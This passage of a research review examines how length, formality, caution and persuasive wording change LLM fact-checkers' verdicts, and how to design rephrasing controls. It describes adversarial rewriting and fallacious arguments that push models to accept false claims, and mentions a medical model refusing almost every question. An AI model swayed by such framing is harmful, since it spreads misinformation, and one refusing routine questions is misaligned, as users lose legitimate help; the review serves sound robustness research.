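The audit by Samieyan Sahneh and Aiello is much larger but observational. They collected 11,943 claims for which Gemini 2.5 Pro had cited a YouTube video, and used three models to judge whether the video's transcript and other text supported each claim. Between 3.7% and 18.7% of the claims were judged unsupported, depending on the judge and the subject. In regressions that included features such as shared vocabulary and similarity to the transcript, only word count was consistently associated with a higher risk of an unsupported verdict.

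A longer claim could receive that verdict because it contained an unsupported detail, or because the judge had more chances to wrongly flag a supported one. The regressions cannot separate these explanations, since they use the judges' verdicts as the outcome. The audit's human annotations could help, but they cover only 203 claims, and Samieyan Sahneh and Aiello do not break down the judges' errors by length.

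Some of the link is probably real, as it may be in the hallucination datasets. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, found through controlled experiments that language models' longer responses had a smaller share of correct facts. They attribute this mainly to models running out of facts they can reliably get right.

### Studies of longer evidence and prompts

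More studies have lengthened the text around the claim. In *Context Shapes LLMs Retrieval-Augmented Fact-Checking Effectiveness*, Bernardelle, Civelli and colleagues (2025) placed the correct evidence inside unrelated text from Wikipedia's article on llamas. They varied the total length from about 2,000 to 16,000 tokens and put the evidence at 11 different positions. Across five models and three datasets, accuracy generally fell as the prompt grew, although two Qwen3 models did worst at about 4,000 tokens and partly recovered at longer lengths.

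Accuracy was also usually highest when the evidence was near the beginning or end of the prompt. With the evidence a fifth of the way through, Llama 3.1 70B's accuracy on FEVEROUS ranged from 83% at its best prompt length to 68% at its worst. With the evidence at the very beginning, accuracy stayed between 83% and 84%.

Longer evidence does not always reduce accuracy. In *LC-Eval* (2025), GPT-4o's sentence-level accuracy on Arabic claims was 63.9% for texts of 4,000 to 8,000 tokens and 71.4% for texts of 32,000 to 64,000 tokens. Over the same ranges, Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy fell from 56.3% to 47.8%. In *SynClaimEval* (2025), training on longer source documents consistently improved verification. Useful source material can apparently affect verification differently from filler.

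The content of the extra text can matter more than its length. In *NumPert*, Aarnes and Setty (2025) tested models on numerical claims, with and without worked examples in the prompt. In one test, they made true claims false by replacing a number with a wrong one written in words. Qwen3-32B rejected 58.8% of these claims when given no examples, 49.8% when given two ordinary examples, and 73.7% when the examples included altered numbers.

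That improvement came with lower accuracy on true claims. When Aarnes and Setty wrote the correct number in words, Qwen3-32B accepted 85.9% of the claims if the prompt had no examples, but only 72.7% if it included the examples of altered numbers. The longer prompt had mainly made the model more willing to reject claims.

These experiments add far more text than rewording a claim does. The shortest prompts in the study by Bernardelle and colleagues had about 2,000 tokens, so ten words of padding in a claim would lengthen them by less than 1%. If those ten words changed a verdict, the length of the prompt probably wouldn't be the reason.

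## How formal, informal and persuasive wording changes a verdict

Tone and length often change together, as in these two invented false claims about the breast-cancer trial:

- Casual (11 words): "You can't join unless your lump is bigger than 5 cm."
- Formal (16 words): "Eligibility is restricted to patients presenting with a primary neoplasm exceeding 50 mm in maximal diameter."

If a verifier rejects the casual claim but accepts the formal one, the cause could be the five extra words, the official tone, or the unfamiliar vocabulary and units.

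### Why tone might matter

Language models learn from text in which journal articles and official guidance are formal and usually accurate, while many health rumours spread through casual posts. A model could therefore learn to treat formal wording as a sign of truth. Lai (2026), in *Are LLMs More Skeptical of Entertainment News?*, cites a 2023 experiment that fits this idea. Wu, Guo and Hooi used language models to rewrite fake news in the style of reputable outlets, and the F1 scores of leading detectors fell by as much as 38%.

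Formal vocabulary can also make the checkable part of a claim harder to find. To reject the formal claim above, a verifier must match "neoplasm" to "tumour" and convert 50 mm to 5 cm before comparing it with the trial's 2 cm limit. A verifier that fails at either step may miss the contradiction, or it may reject the claim as unsupported under the closed-world assumption. It would have the same difficulty with a true claim worded this way. A tendency to accept formal text would instead raise acceptance of both true and false claims, so scoring them separately helps distinguish the two explanations.

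Casual wording causes problems mainly when the verifier has to search for evidence. A keyword search for "lump" will miss a document that uses only "tumour". According to Leite and colleagues' summary of *How Robust are Fact Checking Systems on Colloquial Claims?* (Kim and colleagues, 2021), turning formal claims into colloquial ones made evidence retrieval substantially worse. *When Claims Evolve* (2025) describes a related method that rewrites tweets in several English dialects and checks that the original fact-check still applies to each version.

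### False advice in hospital notes and social-media posts

Some of the most widely reported evidence on tone comes from medicine. In February 2026, Omar, Sorin and colleagues published a study in *The Lancet Digital Health* that tested 20 language models on false medical content. According to *Accessing LLM Vulnerability to Medical Misinformation*, two physicians inserted one false recommendation into each of a set of real hospital discharge notes. Physicians also picked 140 examples of misinformation from public forums and validated a set of short simulated cases.

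The models first answered a neutral question about whether each item contained false information. They then answered versions of the question framed with ten kinds of faulty argument, such as an appeal to authority. The table gives figures from HCPLive's *Mapping Medical Misinformation Risks in the Age of Generative AI* and from Science-Based Medicine, a website that reviews medical claims.

| What varied | Condition | False content accepted |
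|---|---|---|
| Material (neutral question) | Discharge notes | 46.1% |
| Material (neutral question) | Social-media posts | 8.9% |
| Question (all material) | Neutral | 31.7% |
| Question (all material) | Appeal to authority | 35% |
| Question (all material) | Warning of worsening consequences | 34% |
| Question (all material) | Appeal to popularity | 11.9% |

The notes and posts contained different false statements, so the 37-point difference between them cannot establish that how a claim is written matters more to these models than whether it is correct. Eyal Klang, who co-led the study, drew that conclusion, according to Mount Sinai's *Can Medical AI Lie?* One note advised patients with bleeding from an inflamed oesophagus to drink cold milk. The posts repeated common rumours, including some about mammography and garlic. Training data probably include many corrections of such rumours,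 whereas the advice about milk was made up for the study and sounds like ordinary care.

The notes also placed each false recommendation within genuine clinical text, which can obscure an error, and they looked like hospital records. Tone, content, context and apparent source therefore all changed at once, which press coverage has sometimes overlooked. Science-Based Medicine described the posts as a casual version of "the same false claims", and Dennstädt, in *Medical False Statements*, wrote that the notes contained "the same or similar" false information. Reuters' *Medical misinformation more likely to fool AI if source appears legitimate* (2026) attributed the difference to the apparent source, while a comment in *The Lancet*, reposted by the University of Nebraska Medical Center, emphasised authoritative tone.

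The simulated cases give some reason to doubt that clinical language alone is enough to make models accept a false claim. Physicians wrote these cases to be realistic and clinically relevant, yet the models seldom accepted the false claims in them. To isolate the effect of tone, the researchers would have needed to put the same advice about cold milk in both a discharge note and a forum post.

The comparison of questions is better controlled because the false claim stayed the same. HealthExec's *Large-language AI models aren’t immune to medical misinformation* reports that the researchers posed each prompt once in neutral form and ten times with a named fallacy. Eight of the ten framings lowered acceptance or made no significant difference. An appeal to popularity lowered it by 19.8 points, while an appeal to authority raised it by only about 3 points. Persuasive framing seems to have lowered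 acceptance more often than it raised it.

Even this comparison changed the question as well as the framing. In the examples Science-Based Medicine quotes, the neutral version asks whether the text contains an error, while the authority version asks whether the statement is correct. Models may answer those questions differently regardless of who endorses the advice.

The coverage doesn't mention a matching test with true recommendations, so a framing that lowered acceptance may only have made the models more likely to object to any recommendation, true or false. One medical model, MediPhi, accepted no false claims because it refused to answer almost every question. The models also received no evidence to check the advice against, so they had to rely on what they had learned in training.

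Shen, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Truth or Sophistry?*, tried to separate the effect of a persuasive argument from the effect of the false claim it supports. They asked a model a factual question, then presented a false answer without any argument. If the model did not accept it, they followed up with up to three fallacious arguments. On one set of questions, GPT-4 avoided switching to the false answer in 71% of cases on average across ten kinds of fallacy, but in only 39% when the arguments appealed to authority. Llama-3.1-405B resisted appeals to authority in 81% of cases but gave way far more often to arguments that exploited ambiguous words.

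Shen and colleagues gave the model that wrote these arguments a mix of true and invented facts to use. A model that changed its answer may therefore have done so because of the invented facts, regardless of the argument's style.

### The same claims in neutral, informal and persuasive wording

Leite and colleagues used a small language model, Qwen2.5-7B, to reword test claims from FEVER and FEVEROUS in several ways. A neutral paraphrase kept the meaning and tone, and an informal version made the claim conversational. The persuasive versions used 15 techniques, including vague wording, repetition, slogans, and appeals to authority or popularity. The verifiers judged each version with and without gold evidence, which annotators had chosen for the original claim.

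Any rewriting can lower accuracy, because a verifier trained on a benchmark has learned that benchmark's usual phrasing, so the effect of tone is better measured against the neutral paraphrase than against the original claim. The table shows accuracy with gold evidence, averaging the persuasive versions across all 15 techniques.

| Dataset | Verifier | Original | Neutral paraphrase | Informal | Persuasive |
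|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER | RoBERTa | 94.3% | 91.2% | 90.1% | 76.4% |
| FEVER | Llama-3-8B | 90.3% | 86.7% | 87.3% | 76.1% |
| FEVER | Mistral-7B | 91.4% | 87.6% | 89.0% | 76.0% |
| FEVEROUS | RoBERTa | 89.4% | 88.2% | 87.5% | 72.6% |
| FEVEROUS | Llama-3-8B | 85.0% | 83.8% | 84.2% | 76.5% |
| FEVEROUS | Mistral-7B | 88.6% | 88.1% | 87.9% | 76.5% |

Compared with the paraphrase, informal wording lowered accuracy in three of the six rows and raised it in the other three. The differences range from −1.1 to +1.4 points and average close to zero. Most of the drop in accuracy from the original to the informal version therefore probably comes from rewriting in general.

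Persuasive wording had a much larger effect. For RoBERTa on FEVER, it lowered accuracy by 14.8 points more than the paraphrase did. Claims rewritten by Llama-3-8B gave almost the same accuracy on FEVEROUS (72.7%, against 72.6%), so the result does not depend on one rewriting model. When Leite and colleagues used Llama-3-8B as a verifier without training it on these benchmarks, persuasive wording still lowered its accuracy on FEVER with evidence from 89.3% to 77.1%.

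These figures combine true and false claims. The next table separates them for RoBERTa and includes only claims that the model classified correctly before the persuasive rewriting.

| Change in verdict | FEVER, claim only | FEVER, with evidence | FEVEROUS, claim only | FEVEROUS, with evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False claims now accepted | 30.6% | 7.0% | 31.8% | 3.9% |
| True claims now rejected | 21.7% | 39.2% | 29.9% | 44.9% |

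Without evidence, persuasive wording got nearly a third of these false claims accepted. With evidence, it mostly made RoBERTa reject true claims. If RoBERTa was equally accurate on true and false FEVER claims before the rewriting, these figures imply that its acceptance of true claims fell from about 94% to about 60%, while its rejection of false claims fell only to between 90% and 93%. The second drop was small partly because RoBERTa now rejected some false claims it had wrongly accepted before.

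For false claims checked against good evidence, the average effect of tone was much smaller than the fall from 94.3% to 76.4%. The accuracy gap compares two groups of false claims, so that fall alone does not show that tone could easily produce a gap of 12 points.

Some techniques were far more effective than that average. When the verifier was given evidence, vague wording got 38% of false FEVER claims accepted and repetition got 25% accepted, while diverting attention to an unrelated topic worked only 1% of the time. But vague wording can change a claim's content as well as its tone. If a false claim gives an exact number and the rewrite gives an approximate one, the evidence contradicts the rewrite less clearly, which makes the verifier's task harder.

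Vague wording also did the most damage when the system had to find its own evidence. Leite and colleagues measured the share of the gold evidence that appeared in the first five search results. For vague claims, this share fell by 54 percentage points with keyword search and by 44 with a neural retriever, which matches texts by learned similarity. Repetition lowered it by only 6 and 2 points, since the original names and numbers usually remained in the claim. Whether a rewrite keeps those details appears to matter more for retrieval than how persuasive it sounds.

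### The label check

A change in verdict is an error only if rewriting the claim did not change whether it is true. To check for such changes, Leite and colleagues had a trained annotator compare 690 rewritten claims (30 for each of 23 techniques) with the gold evidence, without seeing the originals. They dropped the eight techniques that preserved the label in 80% of cases or fewer and used the other 15 in the experiments.

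Across those 15 techniques, 90.2% of the sampled claims kept their labels, 8.2% could no longer be settled from the evidence, and 1.6% switched between true and false. Across all 23 techniques, 73% kept their labels. With the worst technique, an appeal to fear or prejudice, only 2 of 30 claims did.

The 90.2% figure is probably a little high, because Leite and colleagues calculated it from the same sample they had used to choose the techniques. The samples are also small. If a technique preserved 27 of 30 labels, the 95% confidence interval for its preservation rate is roughly 74% to 97%. The worst technique they kept preserved the label of only one more claim than the best one they dropped.

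Lost labels can account for some of the rejected true claims, because if a true claim becomes impossible to verify, rejecting it is correct under the closed-world assumption. The sample had 450 claims across the 15 techniques, half of them true, and 44 lost their labels. Even if all 44 had been true, they would be about 20% of the true claims, well below the 39.2% that RoBERTa newly rejected on FEVER.

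The way labels were defined may explain more of RoBERTa's apparent errors. The annotator identified a claim's central factual assertion and then checked that assertion against the evidence. Suppose a rewrite adds that everyone is celebrating a song's chart position. If the position is correct, the label stays "true", but there is no evidence of the celebrations, so a strict verifier should reject the whole claim. The previous section called this kind of addition elaboration, and some of the apparent errors may be reasonable responses to it.

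Errors in the original labels also matter. Leite and colleagues give the claim that *Honeymoon* is Lana Del Rey's third major-label record as one example of a false claim that got past the verifier. But the evidence printed beside it describes the album as her "third major-label record", so accepting the claim looks correct.

Rewrites that no longer fit their original label matter even more for the worst-case result. Leite and colleagues simulated an attacker who tries all 15 techniques on each claim and keeps the most damaging version, which reduced RoBERTa's accuracy on FEVER with evidence to 16.4%. If each rewrite independently has a 9.8% chance of no longer fitting its label, about 79% of claims will have at least one such rewrite. The attacker will tend to pick these rewrites because a correct verdict on them can be scored as an error. The worst-case figure also reflects choosing among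 15 attempts, so it doesn't measure the typical effect of persuasive tone.

### The length check

Leite and colleagues concluded that length did not cause the fall in accuracy. The original claims averaged 17.47 tokens and the persuasive ones 18.91, a difference of 1.44. The paraphrases offer some support for this conclusion, since they changed the average length by slightly more (−2.03 tokens) but reduced accuracy much less.

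The average change is small because large increases and decreases offset each other. Diversions to an unrelated topic added 10.35 tokens, while slogans removed 8.95. The typical technique changed the average length by 3.6 tokens in one direction or the other, about a fifth of the original. Leite and colleagues had told the rewriting model to stay within 20% of each claim's length, but seven of the 15 techniques exceeded that limit on average.

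Combining the two datasets hides further differences. FEVER test claims average 8.4 tokens, so rewriting a typical one as a slogan cannot have removed 8.95 tokens. Most of that shortening must have happened in FEVEROUS. Adding ten tokens would more than double the length of a typical FEVER claim but increase that of a typical FEVEROUS claim by about 40%.

To compare the lengths, they used Welch's t-test, which divides the difference between two averages by its standard error:

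t = (x̄₁ − x̄₂) / √(s₁²/n₁ + s₂²/n₂)

Here x̄ is a group's average length, s its standard deviation and n its number of claims. The test gives a p-value, the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the true averages were equal. For the persuasive claims it was 5.45 × 10⁻⁴⁵, which is strong evidence that the average lengths differ.

A large p-value would not have shown that the lengths match, because a real difference can go undetected in a small or noisy sample. To show a match, a researcher has to decide in advance how large a difference would be harmless, then check that all the plausible values fall within that limit. The reported p-value implies a difference in average length of roughly 1.2 to 1.6 tokens, which would pass a limit of two tokens but fail a limit of one. Passing would show only that the averages are close. Welch's test also ignores which rewrite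 belongs to which original, so it cannot show how much individual claims changed.

Leite and colleagues make their better argument by comparing techniques. If extra length helped false claims get accepted, the techniques that added the most tokens should have worked best. They point to four that added many tokens but got almost no false claims past a verifier with evidence. They omit repetition, even though it added the third most tokens (4.58) and was the second most effective technique.

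With repetition included, there is still no sign that the verifier accepts longer false claims more often. Across all 15 techniques, the correlation between the change in length and the share of false claims accepted is about −0.24. With so few techniques, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.67 to 0.31, so a moderate effect in either direction remains possible.

The argument also assumes that length, if it has any effect, makes a verifier more likely to accept a claim. If extra material instead makes rejection more likely, the techniques that produce the longest rewrites should get few false claims accepted and many true ones rejected. The prediction about false claims is consistent with the results. The prediction about true claims cannot be tested, because Leite and colleagues do not break down rejected true claims by technique, even though these account for most of the lost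 accuracy. It would be more informative to compare, within each technique, rewrites that kept the original length with those that did not.

### Direct tests of formality

The cleanest test would give a verifier casual and formal versions of the same false claim, with the same evidence for both. Leite and colleagues tested informal rewrites but did not report separate results for false claims. In *How Robust Is Multimodal Claim Verification to LLM Rewriting?*, Wu, Ho and colleagues (2026) cover the formal side. They tested 11 openly available models on sentences from scientific papers. Each sentence was paired once with a table or figure that supports it and once with an altered version that refutes it, so a model cannot infer the verdict from the wording alone.

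Wu and colleagues had a language model rewrite each sentence in several styles, including a machine-learning conference style and a more cautious one. They ran every verifier ten times per item and recorded how often it judged the claim supported.

Academic style made little difference. It did not significantly change how often any model gave the right verdict on both versions of the evidence. When the evidence refuted the claim, the share of "supported" verdicts changed by between −0.6 and +2.5 percentage points for ten of the models. But the sentences were already academic, so the result is weak evidence of what happens when a plain claim becomes formal. In one example, the rewrite changed an "average" duration to a "mean" one.

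Cautious wording had a clearer effect, making all 11 models more likely to accept refuted claims, by between 2.4 and 9.0 points, and also more likely to accept supported ones. Adding a single cautious word had a smaller effect in the same direction. A rewrite meant to impress reviewers tended to lower acceptance of supported claims, significantly so in six models. If a formal rewrite adds words such as "approximately" or "may", those words could affect the verdict more than the formality does.

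Part of this shift may be justified, since "roughly 30%" is a weaker claim than "30%" and harder to refute. Wu and colleagues removed rewrites that put a cautious word before a number or comparison, and the shift remained. Their filter cannot catch every change in meaning, and human checkers judged only 81.8% of sampled rewrites to be consistent with the originals.

These shifts seldom changed overall accuracy, because most models gave nearly the same verdict in all ten runs. Only two models judged a significantly smaller share of claims correctly with both kinds of evidence when the wording was cautious. Cautious wording improved the F1 score of Qwen3-VL-4B, which had accepted only 68% of supported claims and so benefited from becoming more lenient. Wu and colleagues suggest that style could matter more when a model is undecided. This is a particular concern for adversarial negatives, since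 difficult claims are more likely to leave the verifier undecided.

Lai tested a larger change of style, but on whole news articles and without giving the models evidence. Two of the four models, DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-5.2, had labeled genuine entertainment stories fake more often than genuine hard news. To see whether style was responsible, Lai had DeepSeek-V3.2 rewrite 50 genuine entertainment articles in a hard-news style. DeepSeek labeled 10% of them fake both before and after the rewriting. GPT-5.2's rate rose from 22% to 32%, though it should have fallen if the model favored serious-sounding prose.

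The rise for GPT-5.2 comes from seven articles that it newly called fake and two that it stopped calling fake. An exact test on those nine changes gives a p-value of about 0.18, so chance could easily explain the difference. Lai also resubmitted, unchanged, 249 genuine articles that DeepSeek had called fake, using the same prompt and the setting meant to minimise randomness, and the verdict changed for 94 of them.

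## Designing a rephrasing control

A rephrasing control can test whether wording explains an accuracy gap between two sets of claims only if the reworded claims from one set resemble the claims in the other.

### The procedure

The researcher first chooses a surface property to test. "Style" is too broad, because an instruction to make a claim sound more scientific can change its length, vocabulary and degree of caution at once. In *Style over Substance?*, Macharla Vasu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) studied language models that review research papers. They separately tested how confident the writing sounded and whether it had features typical of native or non-native English writers. They based the rewriting instructions for each property on linguistic research.

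The next step is to measure the property in both groups of false claims. For length, this means comparing the full distributions of word counts, not only the averages. Formality has no agreed measure, but a researcher can count contractions and technical terms, or ask people to rate the claims without telling them which group each came from. These measurements set the target for the rewriting. If the adversarial negatives are about 32 words long, rewriting the standard ones to 60 words would test a difference that the benchmark does not contain.

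In the breast-cancer trial example, the standard negative has 26 words and the adversarial one has 32. A longer and more official version of the standard negative, invented here, could be:

> To be eligible for enrolment in this trial, patients must present with HER2-positive invasive breast cancer, confirmed histologically or cytologically, and with a primary tumour measuring more than 5 cm in diameter.

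This version has 32 words and the same error, a limit of 5 cm instead of the 2 cm in the criteria. Small slips in rewriting could spoil the control. "Approximately 5 cm" would make the error less definite. "Regardless of age" would add an assertion that the evidence might not support, giving a strict verifier a second reason to reject the claim. Saying that patients with tumours over 5 cm "may" enrol would remove the error, because those tumours are also larger than 2 cm.

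After rewriting, the researcher measures the property again, because a rewriting model may not follow its instructions. Macharla Vasu and colleagues counted cautious words ("hedges") and emphatic ones ("boosters") per 1,000 words:

| Version of the papers | Hedges | Boosters |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.5 | 1.9 |
| High confidence | 0.8 | 3.2 |
| Low confidence | 13.6 | 0.7 |

The rewriting both raised and lowered the papers' expressed confidence, but the low-confidence versions differ much more from the originals. Comparing the high- and low-confidence versions therefore mostly measures the effect of added caution.

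Someone then has to check each rewritten claim against the evidence to make sure its label still holds. In *Inside the Unfair Judge* (2026), a study of bias in models that grade answers, three annotators checked each of 500 rewritten answers for lost facts, broken reasoning and missing points.

The same verifier then judges both versions with the same evidence, prompt and settings. It should judge each version several times, because its verdict can change even when the input does not. When Macharla Vasu and colleagues had Gemini 3.5 Flash review the same papers ten times, its ratings had a standard deviation of 1.24 on a ten-point scale. The average difference between its ratings of confident and cautious versions was about 0.2, too small to detect with a handful of papers.

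A result for one verifier may not hold for another. In *Judging the Judges* (2026), models chose between answers of different lengths. When the extra length was filler, Llama and two Gemini models tended to prefer the longer answer, Claude leaned towards the shorter one, and GPT-4o was close to neutral. Averaging across verifiers could cancel out real effects like these.

Finally, the researcher compares the verdicts claim by claim. Suppose a verifier rejects 46 of 50 plain false claims and 45 of the 50 long versions. The difference could come from one changed verdict or from nine, with five correct rejections lost and four gained. The totals are the same either way, but the verifier is much less stable in the second case.

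In tests by Wu and colleagues, rewriting claims in academic style left the F1 score of one model, Qwen3-VL-8B, almost unchanged (0.739 before and 0.740 after). But the model's verdict changed for 12.1% of the claims paired with supporting evidence and 8.8% of those paired with refuting evidence. Some of these changes are probably random. Running the verifier a second time on the original claims would show how many to expect by chance.

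### Two kinds of violation in two styles

Rewording the standard negatives adds one condition to the original comparison. The full design has four conditions, because it also needs plain versions of the adversarial negatives. For the trial example, the plain adversarial negative could be "Women of any geographic or ethnic background can join the trial if they have HER2-positive invasive breast cancer and a primary tumour larger than 2 cm." It has 26 words, the same as the plain standard negative. Their tones match less closely, because the plain standard negative has to keep the phrase "histologically or cytologically" to make the same assertions as the original.

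If the standard negatives are plain and the adversarial ones long and formal, the published accuracy gap is

accuracy(standard, plain) − accuracy(adversarial, long)

Adding and subtracting accuracy(standard, long) splits the gap into two parts:

- **Wording:** accuracy(standard, plain) − accuracy(standard, long)
- **Remainder:** accuracy(standard, long) − accuracy(adversarial, long)

The remainder is the gap between two kinds of violation written in the same style. It includes the effect of the harder logic and of any other difference between the claims that the rewriting did not remove.

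These invented accuracies show how the split works:

| Violation | Plain | Long and formal | Loss due to wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 92% | 90% | 2 points |
| Adversarial | 84% | 78% | 6 points |
| Difference | 8 points | 12 points | |

The published gap is 92 − 78 = 14 points. If the effect of wording is measured on the standard negatives, wording accounts for 2 points and the violation for 12. If it is measured on the adversarial negatives, wording accounts for 6 points and the violation for 8. Both calculations are correct, but they differ because long wording lowers the score more when the violation is already hard to find, which statisticians call an interaction. Four of the 14 points arise only when long wording and a difficult violation occur together, so they can't be attributed to either alone.

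A researcher who reworded only the standard negatives would conclude that wording explains one-seventh of the gap, while one who reworded only the adversarial negatives would conclude that it explains three-sevenths. Averaging the two estimates gives 4 points for wording, but reporting all four accuracies is more informative.

Interactions can be very large. Jeffries (2026), in *Who Verifies the Tools?*, studied a research assistant whose search tools left out important details. One tool reported finding 20 documents when 4,772 matched. Jeffries took 46 false answers that models had written after reading incomplete output like this and asked other models to verify them. He varied the question he asked the verifiers and whether they received the missing facts. The table shows how often the verifiers accepted the false answers.

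| Question to the verifier | Tool output only | With the missing facts |
|---|---|---|
| Is the answer supported? | 96% | 61% |
| Is the answer correct? | 98% | 0% |

Changing the question did not help when the verifiers had only the tool's output, but it lowered false acceptances by 61 points once they had the missing facts. Jeffries was not varying style, but the table shows that a factor with no visible effect in one condition can have a large effect in another.

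### Near-perfect scores can hide an effect

Suppose a verifier scores how well the evidence supports each claim and accepts claims that score above a threshold. Suppose also that long, formal wording raises every score by the same small amount. Most standard negatives start far below the threshold, so they stay below it. More of the adversarial negatives start just below it, so the verifier now accepts some of them.

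If the scores follow a normal distribution, a shift that lowers a rejection rate from 84% to 78% would lower a rate of 99% only to 98.2%. Liu and colleagues reworded 50 claims in each domain, so the second drop would amount to less than half a claim. Models often score high enough on standard negatives for this to matter. GPT-5.4 rejected 94.1% of the standard clinical-trial negatives.

This ceiling explains only part of the interaction in the invented example. The shift that lowers 92% to 90% would lower 84% to about 81%, not to 78%. The other 3 points would mean that long wording really raises the scores of adversarial negatives by more.

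### Why true claims need rewording too

If a verifier accepts more false claims when they are long and formal, the style may make it worse at telling true claims from false ones, or more likely to accept any claim. Rewording only false claims cannot distinguish between these possibilities.

A rephrasing control requires measuring two rates. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of true claims the verifier accepts, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of false claims it accepts. Accuracy on false claims is 100% minus the FPR.

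Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study human judgement, combines these rates into a measure of discrimination, d′, and a measure of the threshold, c. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) applies the standard formulas to language models:

d′ = z(TPR) − z(FPR)

c = −½ [z(TPR) + z(FPR)]

Here z converts a rate into a position on the normal curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. A higher d′ means that the verifier separates true and false claims better. A higher c means that it needs more convincing before it accepts a claim. These invented results show how two different changes can look identical on false claims:

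| Claims | TPR | FPR | Accuracy on false claims | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 80% | 10% | 90% | 2.12 | 0.22 |
| Long, after a threshold shift | 85% | 14% | 86% | 2.12 | 0.02 |
| Long, after a loss of discrimination | 75% | 14% | 86% | 1.75 | 0.20 |

Accuracy on false claims falls by 4 points in both of the lower rows. After a threshold shift, the verifier also accepts more true claims, and a stricter prompt might restore the original balance. If the verifier has instead lost discrimination, meaning it is worse at telling true claims from false ones, a stricter prompt would reduce false acceptances only by rejecting even more true claims.

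The cautious rewrites by Wu and colleagues mostly shifted the threshold. With Qwen3-VL-8B, cautious wording raised the TPR from 67.9% to 74.1% and the FPR from 21.2% to 25.7%. Using the formulas above, d′ rises only from 1.26 to 1.30. For each of the 11 models, d′ changes by less than 0.1 and c moves towards acceptance. *FearCaut-Qwen* (2026), a study of how models assess damaged buildings, uses 0.1 as its limit for treating d′ as unchanged.

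A threshold shift can affect measures that seem to capture discrimination. Wu and colleagues report paired accuracy, the share of claims on which a model gives the right verdict both when shown supporting evidence and when shown refuting evidence. For InternVL3-8B, cautious wording lowered paired accuracy from 20.8% to 13.5%, although d′ stayed at about 0.65. The model already accepted most refuted claims, and cautious wording made it more likely to accept claims, which left fewer pairs with one acceptance and one rejection.

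Added text can also make a model more likely to reject a claim. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had five models check restaurant recommendations against customer reviews. Some recommendations came with an account of how an assistant had supposedly verified them. The models wrongly rejected 39% of the correct recommendations when there was no account and 60% when the accounts were most detailed, and overall accuracy fell from 80% to 70%. They caught at least 99% of the flawed recommendations throughout, so a test of flawed recommendations alone would have shown almost no effect.

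Chen and colleagues attribute the whole drop in accuracy to the threshold. Their estimates of d′ range from 2.25 to 2.68 with no downward trend, but d′ is imprecise when a rate is close to 100%, because a few missed errors can change it considerably. Length was probably not the only cause. False rejections levelled off between the two longest types of account, and the longer accounts also contained more claims of checking.

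Changes intended to shift only a model's threshold can also change d′, the measure of discrimination. In *Represented but misread* (2026), such changes altered d′ by 0.14 on average, in no consistent direction. A small change in d′ after rewording is therefore weak evidence that the verifier has become better or worse at discriminating.

The formulas also assume that the scores for true and false claims are normally distributed with equal spread. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (2026) describes a way to avoid this assumption by collecting confidence ratings as well as verdicts. Each confidence level can serve as a threshold with its own TPR and FPR, and plotting these pairs gives a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. The area under this curve is the AUC introduced earlier. A verifier's threshold has changed if rewording moves it along the same curve, while a drop in the curve itself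 means the verifier has become worse at discriminating.

Liu and colleagues used ROC curves to compare prompts. As their instructions to Gemini 3.0 Flash went from lenient to strict, its results moved along one smooth curve, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 fell on the same curve. They concluded that the two models differ more in threshold than in ability. Long, formal wording could move a verifier along such a curve as a lenient prompt does.

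With true claims included, the design has six conditions: true claims, standard negatives and adversarial negatives, each in both styles. The true claims should be about as complex as the false ones, because if the adversarial negatives combine several facts and the true claims state only one, a difference in d′ may reflect that mismatch.

### Shortening the hard claims

A researcher with limited time might reword only one group of false claims. Lengthening the standard negatives is easier, because a number or name usually survives rewriting, but high scores on those claims can hide an effect. Shortening the adversarial negatives tests wording where it is likely to matter most, but it works only if the cuts leave the error intact. In the trial claim, for example, the researcher can't delete the whole closing phrase about ethnic background. Rewriting both versions with the same model, discussed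 in a later section, helps separate the intended style change from the side effects of rewriting.

### Separating length from formality

A control that makes claims longer and more formal at once measures only their combined effect. To separate them, a researcher needs four versions of each claim, such as these invented ones:

| | Informal | Formal |
|---|---|---|
| Short (11 words) | You can't join unless your tumour is bigger than 5 cm. | Trial eligibility requires the presence of a tumour exceeding 5 cm. |
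| Long (21 words) | If you're hoping to get into this trial, you can't join unless the tumour you've got is bigger than 5 cm. | Eligibility for enrolment in the current trial requires that the prospective participant present with a tumour exceeding 5 cm in size. |

Comparing the rows shows the effect of length, and comparing the columns shows the effect of formality. If length matters only in formal claims, the rows will differ more in the formal column.

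Macharla Vasu and colleagues crossed confident or cautious wording with native or non-native style in a similar way, and instructed the rewriting model to preserve length. When they varied one property at a time across 504 papers, all six reviewing models gave the higher score to the confident version more often than to the cautious one, by a factor of 1.3 to 7. The ratio for native over non-native style was only 0.9 to 1.3. On 126 papers rewritten in all four combinations, four of the six models gave the higher score to confident non-native writing significantly more often than to cautious native writing.

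The weak result for native-style writing could have meant that the rewrites were too subtle for any reviewer to notice. To check, Macharla Vasu and colleagues told three of the models to give substantial weight to linguistic style. These models then favoured the native version by ratios ranging from 2.2 to 6.8. Undetectable rewrites therefore do not explain the original result, although the rewriting may still have changed one of the two properties more than the other.

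A rephrasing control for claim verification could include a positive control, in which the researcher tells a verifier to trust official-sounding claims and checks that its acceptance rate rises. If the rate does not rise, the rewrites may be too mild, or the verifier may not have followed the instruction. A null result from the ordinary verifier would then be weak evidence that style has no effect.

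### Keeping the style and changing the truth

A minimal pair does the opposite of a rephrasing control, keeping the style the same while a small edit changes whether the claim is true. The 2 cm and 5 cm claims form such a pair. The adversarial negative can also be given a true partner by replacing its last seven words with "only if they are Japanese". This version has 30 words, which makes it almost as long as the false one.

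A verifier that accepts both claims in a minimal pair has missed the violation. If it rejects both, its correct verdict on the false claim is little evidence that it detected the violation. Minimal pairs test whether a verifier can tell true claims from false ones written in the same style, but they do not show how a change of style would affect its verdicts. To test that, the researcher has to reword both claims in the same way.

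Keeping the claim identical and changing the evidence, as in the data used by Wu and colleagues, gives the closest match in style. It also reveals failures that an F1 score can hide. Their smallest InternVL3 model had an F1 score of 0.658, but it accepted 84% of claims when the evidence supported them and 81% when the evidence refuted them. It gave the right verdict with both kinds of evidence for only 4.1% of the claims.

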